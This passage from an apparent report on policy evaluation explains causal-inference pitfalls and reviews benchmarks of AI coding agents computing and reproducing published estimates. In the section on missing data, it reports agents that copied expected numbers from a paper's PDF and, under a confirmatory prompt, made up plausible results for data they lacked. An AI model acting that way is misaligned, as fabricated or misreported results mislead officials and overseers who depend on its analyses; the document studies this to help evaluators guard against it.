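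For difference-in-differences, Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2023) let the evaluator assume trends were only roughly parallel. One version assumes that each yearly departure from parallel trends after a law is at most some multiple of the largest one before it. In the earlier example, prescribing fell by 15 more per 100 residents in the law state than in the comparison states. If the largest yearly departure before the law was 3, and later ones were no larger, the first-year effect lies between −18 and −12, before allowing for sampling error. Only a departure at least five times as large could account for the whole drop of 15. By the second year, two departures can add up, so the range extends 6 to either side of the estimate.

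A coding agent should be able to do all of these calculations. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested the simplest one, the E-value, in March 2026. They gave four models summaries of four published health studies and asked for 11 E-values without supplying the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 11 right, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23.

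The models also judged whether hidden confounding could explain each result. DeepSeek V3 answered "possibly" every time. The other three models' verdicts mostly followed the E-value, from "unlikely" at 4.25 to "highly likely" for most values below 1.4. A table that maps E-values to verdicts could do nearly as well. But how worrying an E-value of 2 is depends on what the researchers failed to measure.

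### Asking how people got into the program

The models also suggested unmeasured confounders, which Xiang and colleagues found plausible. Suggesting them is probably the most useful thing a model can do about confounders that nobody recorded. For the job program, a model might suggest motivation, health, access to a car and help from relatives. It can't determine from the data file whether caseworkers gave places to the keenest applicants or to those who had been out of work longest, though someone who worked in the office may know. The two practices would bias the estimate in opposite directions.

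An evaluator can put even a rough answer into the omitted-variable formula. Suppose a former caseworker recalls that the office preferred applicants with cars, so that about half of the trainees had one but only a fifth of the others did. If a separate survey suggests that having a car raises earnings by $4,000 a year, the imbalance accounts for 0.3 × $4,000 = $1,200 of a $1,500 estimate, leaving $300. If the true gap in car ownership was only 10 points, $1,100 remains. The old application forms might show which gap is closer to the truth, and they would be worth finding before running more regressions.

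## Computing the estimate

Once the design is settled, an agent has to write code that computes the effect. If the code crashes, the agent reads the error message and tries again. But if the code runs and computes something other than the effect the official asked about, no error message appears.

### A regression with the wrong sign

The best-known case involves staggered adoption, where places adopt a law in different years. In the prescribing example, comparing two states that adopted the database rule a year apart made a real effect look like zero. Such a comparison can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

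Suppose that without a law, an outcome would have stayed at 0 in two states for three periods. State E adopts the law early, in period 2, and the law raises its outcome by 1 in that period and by 4 in the next. State L adopts it late, in period 3, and the law raises its outcome by 1.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State E | 0 | 1 (law) | 4 (law) |
| State L | 0 | 0 | 1 (law) |

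Every effect is positive, and their average is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The traditional way to estimate it is the two-way fixed effects regression:

Yₛₜ = aₛ + bₜ + βDₛₜ + eₛₜ

Here aₛ and bₜ are the state and period intercepts, D is 1 where the law is in force, and β is meant to measure the law's effect. These six numbers give β = −0.5, so an agent would report that the law lowered the outcome.

In *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) use an example like this one to explain what goes wrong. They draw on a result by Andrew Goodman-Bacon, who showed that β is a weighted average of simple difference-in-differences comparisons. Each one compares a place that adopts the law with a place whose status stays the same. Here there are two, with equal weight:

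- From period 1 to period 2, E adopts the law and L doesn't have it yet: (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1.
- From period 2 to period 3, L adopts the law and E already has it: (1 − 0) − (4 − 1) = −2.

The average is −0.5. The first comparison is sound, but the second uses E as a control while the law is still changing E's outcome. The law caused all of E's rise of 3, but the regression subtracts it as if L would have risen by the same amount without the law. Economists call this a "forbidden comparison".

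Written in terms of the three effects, the coefficient is

β = 1 × 1 − ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = −0.5

so the largest effect counts against the law. The negative weight arises because the regression compares each value of D with what the state and period averages predict. E has the law in two-thirds of the periods, both states have it in period 3, and half of all the observations have it, so the prediction for E in period 3 is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. The actual value is 1. E therefore looks less treated than expected, and the regression uses it as a comparison observation.

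If E's effect had stayed at 1, both comparisons and the regression would have given 1. But the effects of many laws grow or fade over time. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 26 of the 100 most-cited articles that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019 used at least one two-way fixed effects regression. Published code used to train a language model probably includes many of these regressions, often without any warning.

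Adding a state that never adopts the law only partly corrects the estimate. If this third state's outcome stays at 0 throughout, β rises to 1. That has the right sign but is only half the true average, because the weight on E's effect of 4 is now zero.

### What the newer estimators change

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's estimator avoids forbidden comparisons by calculating a separate effect for each group of places that adopted at the same time. For places that adopted in period g, the effect in period t is

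effect(g, t) = (average change from g − 1 to t in those places) − (average change from g − 1 to t in places that still have no law at t)

The evaluator then averages these effects with weights that suit the question, for example by how many places are in each group.

In the two-state example, the formula gives an effect of 1 for E in period 2 and no estimate for period 3, because by then every state has the law. The other two effects can't be estimated from these data, which may disappoint an official who wanted all three. With the third state included, the formula gives effects of 1, 4 and 1, which average 2.

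Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham studied the event-study graph, which shows the estimated effect for each year before and after adoption. Evaluators use the years before adoption to check for parallel trends. Sun and Abraham showed that when effects differ between groups, the standard regression can mix the effects from different years into a single point on the graph. The points before adoption can then look flat when trends differed, or sloped when trends were parallel. Their estimator gives each adoption group its own coefficient for each year, then averages the coefficients across groups, weighting by group size. In the three-state example, it gives 1 for the period of adoption (from E and L) and 4 for the period after (from E alone).

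The choice of estimator can change the conclusion in real data too. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines open-source software projects that started using the AI coding tool Cursor at different times. For one outcome, the two-way fixed effects regression gave a statistically significant increase of 17.83%, while two newer estimators gave +2.63% and −0.73%, neither significant. But the newer estimators don't always agree with each other. For code complexity, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave −3.80%, while the other two methods gave increases of 26% and 42%. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method adjusts only for characteristics measured before adoption, which may explain part of the gap. Liu and Xu, in *Modern DID Methods*, list seven of these newer estimators, so "a modern estimator" is too vague for a report.

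None of this guarantees a sound standard error. *Improved Inference for CSDID* (2026) finds that Callaway and Sant'Anna's procedure produces false positives at least as often as the older methods do when there are few places, or few that adopted the law, as is often the case with state laws.

### One method in six software packages

An agent that picks a suitable estimator will normally call a package someone else wrote. In *Six Packages, One Estimator* (2026), Scott Cunningham had Claude Code run Callaway and Sant'Anna's method in six packages across three programming languages. Each package was used to estimate how opening community mental health centers affected the homicide rate in 5,172 Brazilian municipalities, which opened the centers in different years.

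Without control variables, all six packages estimated an increase of about 0.31. When Cunningham added a single control for population, five of them gave estimates from 0.45 to 1.15. The sixth was too unreliable to use. With more controls, the popular R package `did` returned an effect of exactly zero for every group and year in 9 of the 16 specifications, with no standard error and no warning. An agent that pasted this result into a report could tell a minister that the centers had no effect on homicide.

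The zeros came from a rounding problem. One control, a population trend, had values around 10 billion, while another, the rural share, was around 0.4. Computers store only about 16 significant digits, and the package's calculation couldn't handle both at once. When Cunningham put all the controls on the same scale, the zeros became estimates between 0.49 and 0.72.

The packages still disagreed after rescaling. A few very unusual municipalities had almost no comparable municipalities without a center, and the packages handle such cases differently. Two packages also default to another variant of the method, so some of the disagreement comes from different statistics rather than a software fault. In the three specifications that left out the population trend, the five packages nearly agreed even before rescaling.

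Even packages that produce identical estimates can report different standard errors. *How csdid compares with other DiD Stata commands* explains that some packages treat the share of places in each adoption group as fixed, while others count it as a source of uncertainty, so an evaluator needs to record the package, its version and its settings. Cunningham's audit also shows how useful agents can be, since Claude Code wrote all 96 scripts and few people would write the same analysis in three languages by hand.

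### How often working code is wrong

*CausalVerify*, from September 2026, tests whether code that runs also gives the right answer. Zhang and colleagues score four layers of an analysis separately:

1. Method recognition: did the model name the right type of design?
2. Design specification: did it get the estimand, variables, sample and assumptions right?
3. Executable implementation: did its code run?
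4. Estimand recovery: did the code produce the reference estimate?

The first part of the test uses 100 synthetic scenarios: 30 on difference-in-differences, 24 on event studies of financial markets, 24 on instrumental variables and 22 on regression discontinuity. A model reads the research question, a description of the data and a preview of the file, then writes R code in a single response. Zhang and colleagues run the code and compare its estimate with the one their own code produced from the same data.

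| Model, tested March–April 2026 | Scripts that ran (of 100) | Correct estimates | Correct, among scripts that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 88 | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 | 98.0% |
| o3 | 50 | 46 | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1-128k) | 45 | 10 | 22.2% |
| All seven | 426 | 360 | 84.5% |

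Of the 426 scripts that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed to produce a correct estimate. Of these, 26 gave no usable estimate, which an official would notice, and the other 40 gave a wrong number. More than half of the failures came from the old Kimi model. Without it, 31 of 381 scripts failed, about 8%.

The default standard for accuracy is lenient. An estimate passes if it is within 50% of the reference, so if the reference is $1,500, anything from $750 to $2,250 counts as correct. With a 10% tolerance, 27.2% of the scripts that ran would have failed. Leaving out the 26 scripts that produced no estimate, about a fifth gave a number that was more than 10% off.

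Reporting the wrong line of a regression table was a common mistake. In the prescribing example, the law state went from 100 to 80 prescriptions per 100 residents and the comparison states went from 50 to 45. A regression on these four numbers prints three coefficients besides the intercept: +50 for being the law state, −5 for the later period, and −15 for being the law state in the later period. Only the −15 is the estimated effect. A script that reports the first coefficient makes it look as if the law doubled prescribing, when +50 is the gap between the law state and the comparison states before the law.

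The text around a result and the model's confidence in it were little help in spotting errors. In a simple keyword check, the direction of the effect in the written answer matched the true direction for 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60.0% of the incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues asked the models how confident they were in each estimate. For every model except Gemini, average confidence differed by at most 7.5 percentage points between right and wrong answers. Gemini's gap was about 23 points, but the sample was small.

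The test can't show whether a model would avoid the −0.5 in the two-state example, because its reference estimate for difference-in-differences is the two-way fixed effects coefficient. That coefficient is fine for the benchmark's simple datasets, but a model that used the same regression on staggered laws would be wrong.

### Giving the models the right design

The second part of *CausalVerify* consists of 23 pairs, each with a published study and a synthetic dataset that has the same structure. A model first reads a description of the study's question and setting that doesn't name the method, and commits to a design before it sees any data. In a separate call, it receives its design and a list of the dataset's columns, and writes a Python script. Zhang and colleagues run that script on 20 versions of the dataset. They then repeat the coding step with the reference design instead of the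 model's.

The scoring is much stricter than in the first part. The estimate must be within half a standard error of the reference, and the model's standard error must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference standard error. For a reference of $1,500 with a standard error of $600, only estimates between $1,200 and $1,800 pass.

Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, took this test in August 2026. They recovered the reference estimate and standard error for 15.0% of the datasets using their own designs and for 51.5% using the reference design.

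Bad designs may not have caused the whole difference. The reference version also gave the models conventions for the units, the sample rules and the type of standard error, and a competent economist could easily choose different ones. Recovery still rose from 21.1% to 53.6% when standard errors were ignored, so the conventions for standard errors can't explain most of the gain. The units and sample rules might explain some of it.

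Most of the 48.5% that still failed with the reference design probably failed because the scripts didn't run. In the cases where a model's scripts ran under both designs, recovery rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. The models had one attempt, with no chance to see an error message, and could use only Python's standard library, a numerical library and two data-handling libraries. None of GPT-4o's scripts using its own designs ran, because they all broke the same rule of the test. These failures are less worrying, since a coding agent would fix many of them within minutes.

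Coding agents usually run their code and fix the errors it returns, which helps less when the code runs but the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave models one chance to repair their failed analyses from this part of the test. If the script had crashed, they passed on the error message. If it had run, they said only that its results were outside the accepted range, which nobody would tell an agent in a real evaluation. The models then got at least one dataset right in 22.9% of the cases where nothing had run, but in only 7.1% of the cases where the code had run and every result was wrong.

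A small pilot on six pairs used a newer model, GPT-5.6. With the reference design, it was right on every dataset for all six. With its own designs, it was right on every dataset it completed for three pairs. For a fourth, based on Melissa Dell's study of a colonial forced-labor system in Peru, it chose a different running variable and sample from the reference. The script ran on all 20 datasets and was wrong on all 20, with an effect that changed sign from one to the next. For a fifth pair, its plan needed at least 120 days of earlier stock prices when the file had only 60 days in all, and its script stopped with an error. That was the right thing to do, although the test counts it as a failure. (The researchers excluded the sixth because their own instructions were ambiguous.)

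### Two models with the same wrong answer

An earlier prototype of the test had four tasks, including a regression discontinuity. All nine models wrote code that ran for that task, but only six got the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model both returned 5.075, when the reference estimate was 1.428. For the rural grocery stores, the same proportional error would turn a 6-point rise in survival into a 21-point rise.

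Both models had run rdrobust, a standard package for regression-discontinuity designs, on a truncated range of the data, which left about 21 effective observations near the cutoff. The output looked ordinary, and an overseer who asked a second model to check the first could have received the same estimate to three decimal places. The effective number of observations would have been a better clue to the problem.

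### How much to trust CausalVerify's numbers

Some of the failures were due more to the test's limits on response length than to the models. In the first part, the limit of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) cut off 55 of Gemini's 100 responses, and 43 of those contained no code block. The limit in the second part was twice as high, but 35 responses still reached it.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring of the first part three times after they had collected most of the outputs. The share of scripts that ran but were scored as failures fell from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. The changes seem reasonable. For example, the first version penalized models for random noise in the data, because it compared their estimates with the effect built into the simulation. The models ranked in the same order under the first and last versions. But the failure rate depends so much on the scoring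 that it is only a rough guide to how often agents make mistakes. The design scores changed even more. The share of designs with no critical mismatch with the reference rose from 12.3% to 74.9% after reviewers dismissed mismatches on points that the models' instructions hadn't settled.

A more serious concern is that Claude-family agents built the reference designs and the synthetic datasets for the 23 pairs, with an author approving the designs in batches. The two Claude models did best with those references. When the Claude models are excluded, recovery still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%, so the gain doesn't depend on them. The evidence is weaker for six pairs that Zhang and colleagues built later, on which recovery rose from 6.1% to 24.1%. On the last two, the only ones for which they had fixed every convention in advance, the entire gain came from the Claude models, which got every dataset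 right. The other models went from 0.5% to zero. Claude may be better at hard tasks, or it may share habits with the agents that wrote the answers, and two pairs are too few to determine which.

### Messier data

Models do worse on real data than on synthetic data, and choosing the method is only part of the problem. In *CauSciBench*, Acharya and colleagues gave seven models more than 300 questions and also scored their choice of variables. On real studies, four OpenAI models picked the right outcome variable at least 93% of the time and the right treatment 78–84%, but their accuracy on control variables was only 49–55%. Real files also have more columns than synthetic ones, and many contain text that a script must convert into numbers before it can run a regression.

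*CauSciBench* accepts an estimate only if it is within 5% of the reference, which for the job program means $1,425 to $1,575. This makes its scores hard to compare with *CausalVerify*'s. The models it tested also had to choose the method and do the calculation in a single task, so a wrong estimate alone doesn't show which step failed. Shi and colleagues object that the benchmark leaves out much of what an evaluator does, because it supplies the data in advance and concentrates on calculation.

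Better tools can help a model complete more analyses without making it reliable. *Can AI Master Econometrics?* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a library of tested functions for the common designs. The agent completed nearly all of its tasks, while models writing code directly completed fewer than half of the complex ones. But its replication rate on tasks from published papers was only a little above 40%, compared with 30% for the alternatives. These results date from the time of GPT-4o. A newer system, *Causal AI Scientist*, follows a decision tree to choose a method, then runs diagnostic checks that can make it choose again. It had the best average performance on *CauSciBench* across families of models, though some strong models also did well with other prompts.

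The most encouraging result comes from Mathematica, an American research organization that evaluates public programs. In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) built 35 tasks from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Some tasks asked for population figures and others for causal effects. Models either answered by reasoning alone or wrote and ran Python code, which they could revise. Without the data they made large errors, which is reassuring because correct answers would have suggested memorization.

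Using code, ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right, according to a summary by Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026). Other models' scores varied widely. There were so few tasks that even if 30 of the 35 were causal, ChatGPT 5.1's true error rate could be as high as 10%. Still, the result suggests that a model from late 2025 could carry out standard causal calculations when it had real data and could correct its code.

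Oddly, ChatGPT 5.1 didn't get a perfect score on the population figures, where the models' accuracy ranged from 75% to 92%. Such figures are tricky partly because of survey weights, which show how many people each respondent represents. Suppose a survey reaches 600 rural people who each represent 100 residents, and 400 urban people who each represent 400. If half of the rural respondents and three-quarters of the urban ones have jobs, 60% of the respondents are employed, but the weighted figure, which describes the population, is 68%. A script that omits the weights still runs without an error and prints 60%.

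Nigenda and colleagues also found that poorly labeled variables and ambiguous documentation made the models less accurate. In the sixth pair of the GPT-5.6 pilot, for example, the model estimated an effect per $1,000, as planned, but the dataset's column used a different unit that the instructions didn't make clear. Its estimates and standard errors were both about 1,055 times too large. Their ratio was nearly the same as in the reference, so a test of statistical significance would not have revealed the error. An official can prevent this kind of mistake by writing the unit next to every column name before handing over the file.

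## Reproducing and replicating published findings

Another way to test a coding agent is to have it redo a published study and compare the results. Officials might also find this useful. For example, if a minister wants to cite a paper in which job training raised earnings by $1,500, an agent could check the paper first.

Checking a paper can mean four different tasks, and a failure has different causes in each.

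| Task | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code on their data | Files are missing, the software has changed, or the published number didn't come from this code |
| Rebuild the analysis from the paper's text, using the same data | The paper omits or misdescribes a step, or whoever rebuilt the analysis made a mistake |
| Vary the choices, using the same data | The conclusion depends on a choice that other researchers could reasonably make differently, or the alternative is less precise |
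| Test the claim on new data | The first result was due to chance or bias, the effect differs in the new setting, or the new sample is too small |

None of these failures proves that training doesn't raise earnings. If the code won't run because a file is missing, we know no more about training than before. A failure on new data is more informative, but it can happen even when training does raise earnings. If the true effect is $1,500, a new study with a standard error of $1,000 will find a significant gain only about a third of the time.

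### How often people succeed

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best human baseline. Teams of researchers spent an average of 13 working days on each of 110 articles from 12 leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. They reproduced more than 85% of the published claims from those materials.

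The teams then made other reasonable choices with the same data. Of the estimates that had been statistically significant, 72% stayed significant with the same sign. The share was 64% when they changed the sample and 45% when they changed how the outcome was measured, though the 45% comes from just 96 re-estimates. With new data, the share was 87%. It may be higher partly because the teams could try this only where suitable data existed, and it often meant adding recent waves of the same survey.

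These figures are probably too high for research in general. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study that requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* from their authors and could reproduce only 26% of the papers. The more experienced teams in the *Nature* project also found lower robustness, so the 72% would probably have been lower if all the teams had been as experienced.

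Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting trivial ones such as broken file paths. Some were serious, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabeled treatment variable. A study with such an error can still pass the first of the four tasks perfectly.

They also found that published test statistics pile up just above the threshold for significance, which is strong evidence of publication bias. This bias makes published effects too large. Suppose a training program's true effect is $600 and every study of it has a standard error of $600. About one study in six would find a significant gain, and those studies would report about $1,500 on average. If journals publish only those studies, a language model trained on the journals will learn that the program raises earnings by $1,500. A benchmark that uses the published figure as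 its reference estimate will score $1,500 as right and $600 as wrong. Similarly, an agent that found and removed the duplicated observations could lose points.

### Rerunning the authors' code

SocSci-Repro-Bench tests agents on the first task. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, collected 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, and wrote 221 tasks about their results. They ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that came out the same every time. The agents received the data and code with names and titles removed, and had no web access. These are the averages over three runs, from the June 2026 version:

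| Agent | Tasks right | Papers with every task right | Tasks with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

The code in most of the shared folders didn't run on a new computer without changes. Packages were missing, or a script looked for a file in a folder that existed only on the author's laptop. Claude Code fixed every such problem without help. Codex often could not, even with extra instructions. An earlier draft, *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, reports that Codex scored only 47.2% when given the same prompt as Claude Code.

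Both agents now have successors, and agents have improved very quickly at this kind of work. In 2024, the best agent, using GPT-4o, scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an older test of the same skill.

The researchers left out papers whose code doesn't reproduce the results, so the 93.4% isn't the chance that an agent could rerun a paper picked at random. Some of the questions are also very easy. The draft's examples include reporting the label on a graph's vertical axis and answering a yes-or-no question about whether an effect is significant.

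### Did the agents remember the answers?

An agent that saw a paper in training could give the published number without running the analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues tested for this in three ways.

The first test for memorization compared the agents' accuracy on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude Code got 93.3% of tasks right for the older papers and 96.2% for the newer ones, and Codex's two scores were also nearly equal. If memory had helped much, the agents should have done worse on the newer papers.

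They then asked the agents to identify each paper from its anonymized files. Claude Code gave the correct title for 18.5% of the papers and the correct title, authors, journal and year for 11.1%. Codex didn't fully identify any. As in *EconCausal*, failing to name a paper doesn't rule out recall, so this test provides weaker evidence than the comparison by date.

The third test, on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, is less reassuring. Both agents scored 100% with titles and authors visible, as they are in the original benchmark. With the names removed, Claude Code fell to 88.9% of tasks and Codex to 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that visible names inflate scores because the agents can retrieve or infer answers from them. That seems likely, but the editing that removed the names may also have broken some of the code. Codex answered every task when names were visible but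 left 16.7% unanswered when they were hidden, perhaps because of broken code or because it could no longer fill in remembered answers when the code failed.

A government that wants to know whether an agent can check new work should test the agent on unpublished studies, or at least on anonymized studies published after its training cutoff.

### When the data are missing

Ten of the SocSci-Repro-Bench tasks can't be done because necessary data or code are missing, and the right answer is to report that. When the agents weren't given the published paper, Claude Code reported the problem every time. Codex reported it in either 90% or 100% of its attempts; Alizadeh and colleagues give both figures.

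When the agents also received the paper as a PDF, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten tasks fell to 63.3%, while Codex scored 90.0%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. The PDF slightly raised Claude Code's score on the whole benchmark, from 93.4% to 94.5%, so the overall score alone would not show this problem.

The researchers then added a confirmatory prompt that told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's. An official could easily write a similar prompt in good faith. With this prompt, accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Both agents made up plausible results using numbers from the PDF.

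Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that such prompts can lead agents to engage in specification search, which means trying many specifications and reporting those that give a wanted result. Their evidence is weak. The agents had the PDF in this test too, so the fair comparison is with the PDF alone. Only Codex did worse than it had with the PDF alone (60%, down from 90%), and each percentage comes from 30 attempts. On the other tasks, the supplied code already gave the published result, so an agent had nothing to search for. The test does show that agents sometimes report results for data they don't have, which is at least as worrying for an overseer. A simple precaution is to keep the published results away from the agent that is checking them.

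### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, took this precaution after agents in early versions of their system often copied the results they were supposed to reproduce. Their four-step test covers 48 economics and political science papers that human teams had already reproduced in full.

1. A language model reads the paper and writes a description of its methods without any results. It also copies the layout of each table with the numbers blanked out.
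2. An agent gets the description, the empty tables and the original data, but not the paper or its code. It writes new code and fills in the tables.
3. A program compares each number with the published one.
4. Another agent compares the old and new code to find out why any numbers differ.

Kohler and colleagues tested seven agents, each combining a model with software that lets it run code. The rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the originals in 78% to 91% of cases, depending on the agent. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time, only 10 points less than the worst agent. The best agent was GPT-5.4 running in the open-source tool OpenCode. More than 80% of its coefficients fell inside the original 95% confidence interval, compared with just over half for the weakest agent.

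These percentages leave out coefficients that the agents never produced, about a fifth of the total for the best agent. If those count as failures, the share of coefficients for which it got the right sign falls from 91% to roughly 74%. Some of the missing coefficients were impossible to produce because the shared data were incomplete, so a fair figure lies between the two. The interval test is also lenient, as it was in CausalReasoningBenchmark.

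The largest group of differences arose because the paper described its code incompletely or wrongly. In one case, the data recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper didn't specify which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code guessed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly guessed 200. A person with only the paper would have had to guess too, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish their code. The agents' own mistakes were the second-largest group, though a fairly small part of the total for the strongest agents. An AI agent assigned these causes, so the exact shares are uncertain.

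Kohler and colleagues also compared five papers from before the models' training cutoff with five from after it. They found no significant difference in performance, but ten papers are too few to detect a moderate difference.

In a larger test, reported in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyze 180 studies and gave it the published papers as well. When it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect ($750 for the fictional job program) only 24% of the time. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 came that close in 34% and 31% of studies. Some of the misses are unsurprising because the original data were unavailable for some studies, so the models analyzed data from a replication instead.

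Human analysts had already reanalyzed 82 of these studies. Opus 4.7 agreed with the published conclusion in 95% of them and the human analysts in 83%. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because, as Holtdirk and colleagues point out, its higher agreement may only mean that it stayed closer to the paper. The model had read the paper and was told to test its claim, while the human analysts may have followed their own reasonable approach. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only at 0.11 with those from the human reanalyses.

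### Varying the choices

Agents make it easy to try hundreds of specifications of the same study. Gao and Xiao (2026) did this in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* for 324 papers on 13 events, including state laws on corporate takeovers. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 first tried to reproduce each paper's main estimate. They then listed the choices behind it, combined the defensible options into a grid, and estimated every specification in that grid (the median grid had 192).

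The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, 68% of a paper's specifications kept the published sign, but only 25% kept the sign and were significant at the 10% level.

That 42% doesn't mean the other papers are wrong, because the agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers and usually had to rebuild the dataset from newer versions of commercial databases. Their success rate was 46 percentage points higher when they found the authors' materials.

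The 25% also isn't directly comparable to the 72% in the *Nature* project, because the human teams often changed one thing at a time and had the authors' data, while the agents changed several things at once. Among the claims Gao and Xiao reproduced, 81% held in the paper's own specification with standard errors computed under the grid's rules. That fell to 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more. In both projects, the results depended heavily on how the outcome was defined.

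Gao and Xiao think a study can be credible without holding in every specification, because some options only add noise and can make a real effect statistically insignificant. A result is more worrying when one choice determines it, as happened for 16% of the claims. An overseer can then ask for an argument about that choice. For example, if a training program raises earnings only when the evaluator drops people with no earnings, the overseer can examine that decision without looking at the other 191 specifications.

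In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), the same researchers studied ten papers from a management journal that supplied its authors' data and code. Their agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten. Yet in eight of the ten, fewer than half of the valid specifications kept the published sign and were significant at the 5% level. One of these papers used staggered difference-in-differences. Its code reproduced the published estimate, but when the agents excluded "forbidden comparisons" with places that already had the treatment, no valid specification supported the published conclusion.

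The sensitivity of findings to analytical choices varies by field and by method of checking. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), Dickerson, Lam and colleagues had agents examine 20 papers based on an American cancer registry. The agents flagged potentially decisive choices in only 9.5% of the findings they had fully reproduced.

### Testing a claim on new data

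Most of these tests use studies already known to be reproducible, so an agent that always confirms the paper would do well. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes failures. It uses 39 claims from the social and behavioral sciences that human teams had tested on new data. For 20 of the claims, the new data met the criteria the team had set in advance, usually a significant effect in the original direction, and for the other 19 they didn't.

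An agent reads the paper, searches the web for suitable new data, plans the analysis, runs it and gives a verdict. The agents had the human team's code in the main test.

| Model | Same verdict as the human team |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.9% |
| o3 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.7% |
| Always answering "it replicates" | 51.3% |

The last row is 20 out of 39. With so few claims, GPT-5's true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model would probably do better.

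Finding the data was much harder for the agents than carrying out the analysis. GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95% on carrying out the analysis, which means that many of their wrong verdicts came from analyses that ran. For the 19 studies whose new data were online, GPT-5 found at least one of the right sources for 12 and all of them for only 3. The researchers gave the agents the correct data before the analysis began, so these failures didn't affect the verdicts, but they could affect those of an agent working alone.

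### Extending a study of voting by mail

In January 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall had Claude Code update one of his own papers. The original, from 2020, studied counties in California, Utah and Washington that switched at different times to mailing every registered voter a ballot. It found that the switch raised turnout by about two percentage points and had little effect on the Democrats' share of the vote.

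In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, Hall says Claude wrote the instructions from the old paper and its files. By his account, Claude Code then reproduced the original results, collected data on the elections from 2020 to 2024, and wrote a new paper in about an hour, while he did little more than tell it to continue. Another political scientist, Graham Straus, separately did the same extension by hand.

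*How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) compares the results. The table shows effects in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Outcome | Original, to 2018 | Claude Code, to 2024 | By hand, to 2024 | By hand, counting all mailed ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.3) | 0.9 (0.4) |
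| Turnout | 2.1 (0.9) | 2.6 (0.6) | 2.3 (0.5) | 2.2 (0.8) |

Claude Code matched the original coefficients exactly and came very close to Straus's new ones. It gave the right adoption date for 29 of the 30 counties that had joined California's Voter's Choice Act program. It got Imperial County wrong, but so did Straus at first, because the official website was confusing. For elections where both had collected data, their vote shares and turnout figures were almost identical.

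It also left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, although the original study had used such races. It defined turnout differently from the original paper and kept poor records of where its data came from. These were ordinary mistakes, and they had little effect on the main estimates.

Its new analyses were worse. Hall had asked it to compare the periods before and after 2018, but it never did. It tried excluding the 2024 election when the instructions were to exclude 2020. According to the paper, one graph covered only counties that eventually joined the program, but the code included others.

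The most important problem is in the last column. In 2020 California began mailing a ballot to every voter in every county because of the pandemic, and it later made this permanent. Claude Code kept using the dates when counties joined the Voter's Choice Act, as the original paper had, and didn't mention the new law. From 2020 on, it was therefore comparing counties that all mailed every voter a ballot. In the earlier formula for miscoded laws, p₁ and p₀ are both 100%, so these comparisons would show no effect of mailed ballots, however large the true effect was. They can show at most the effect of the program's other parts.

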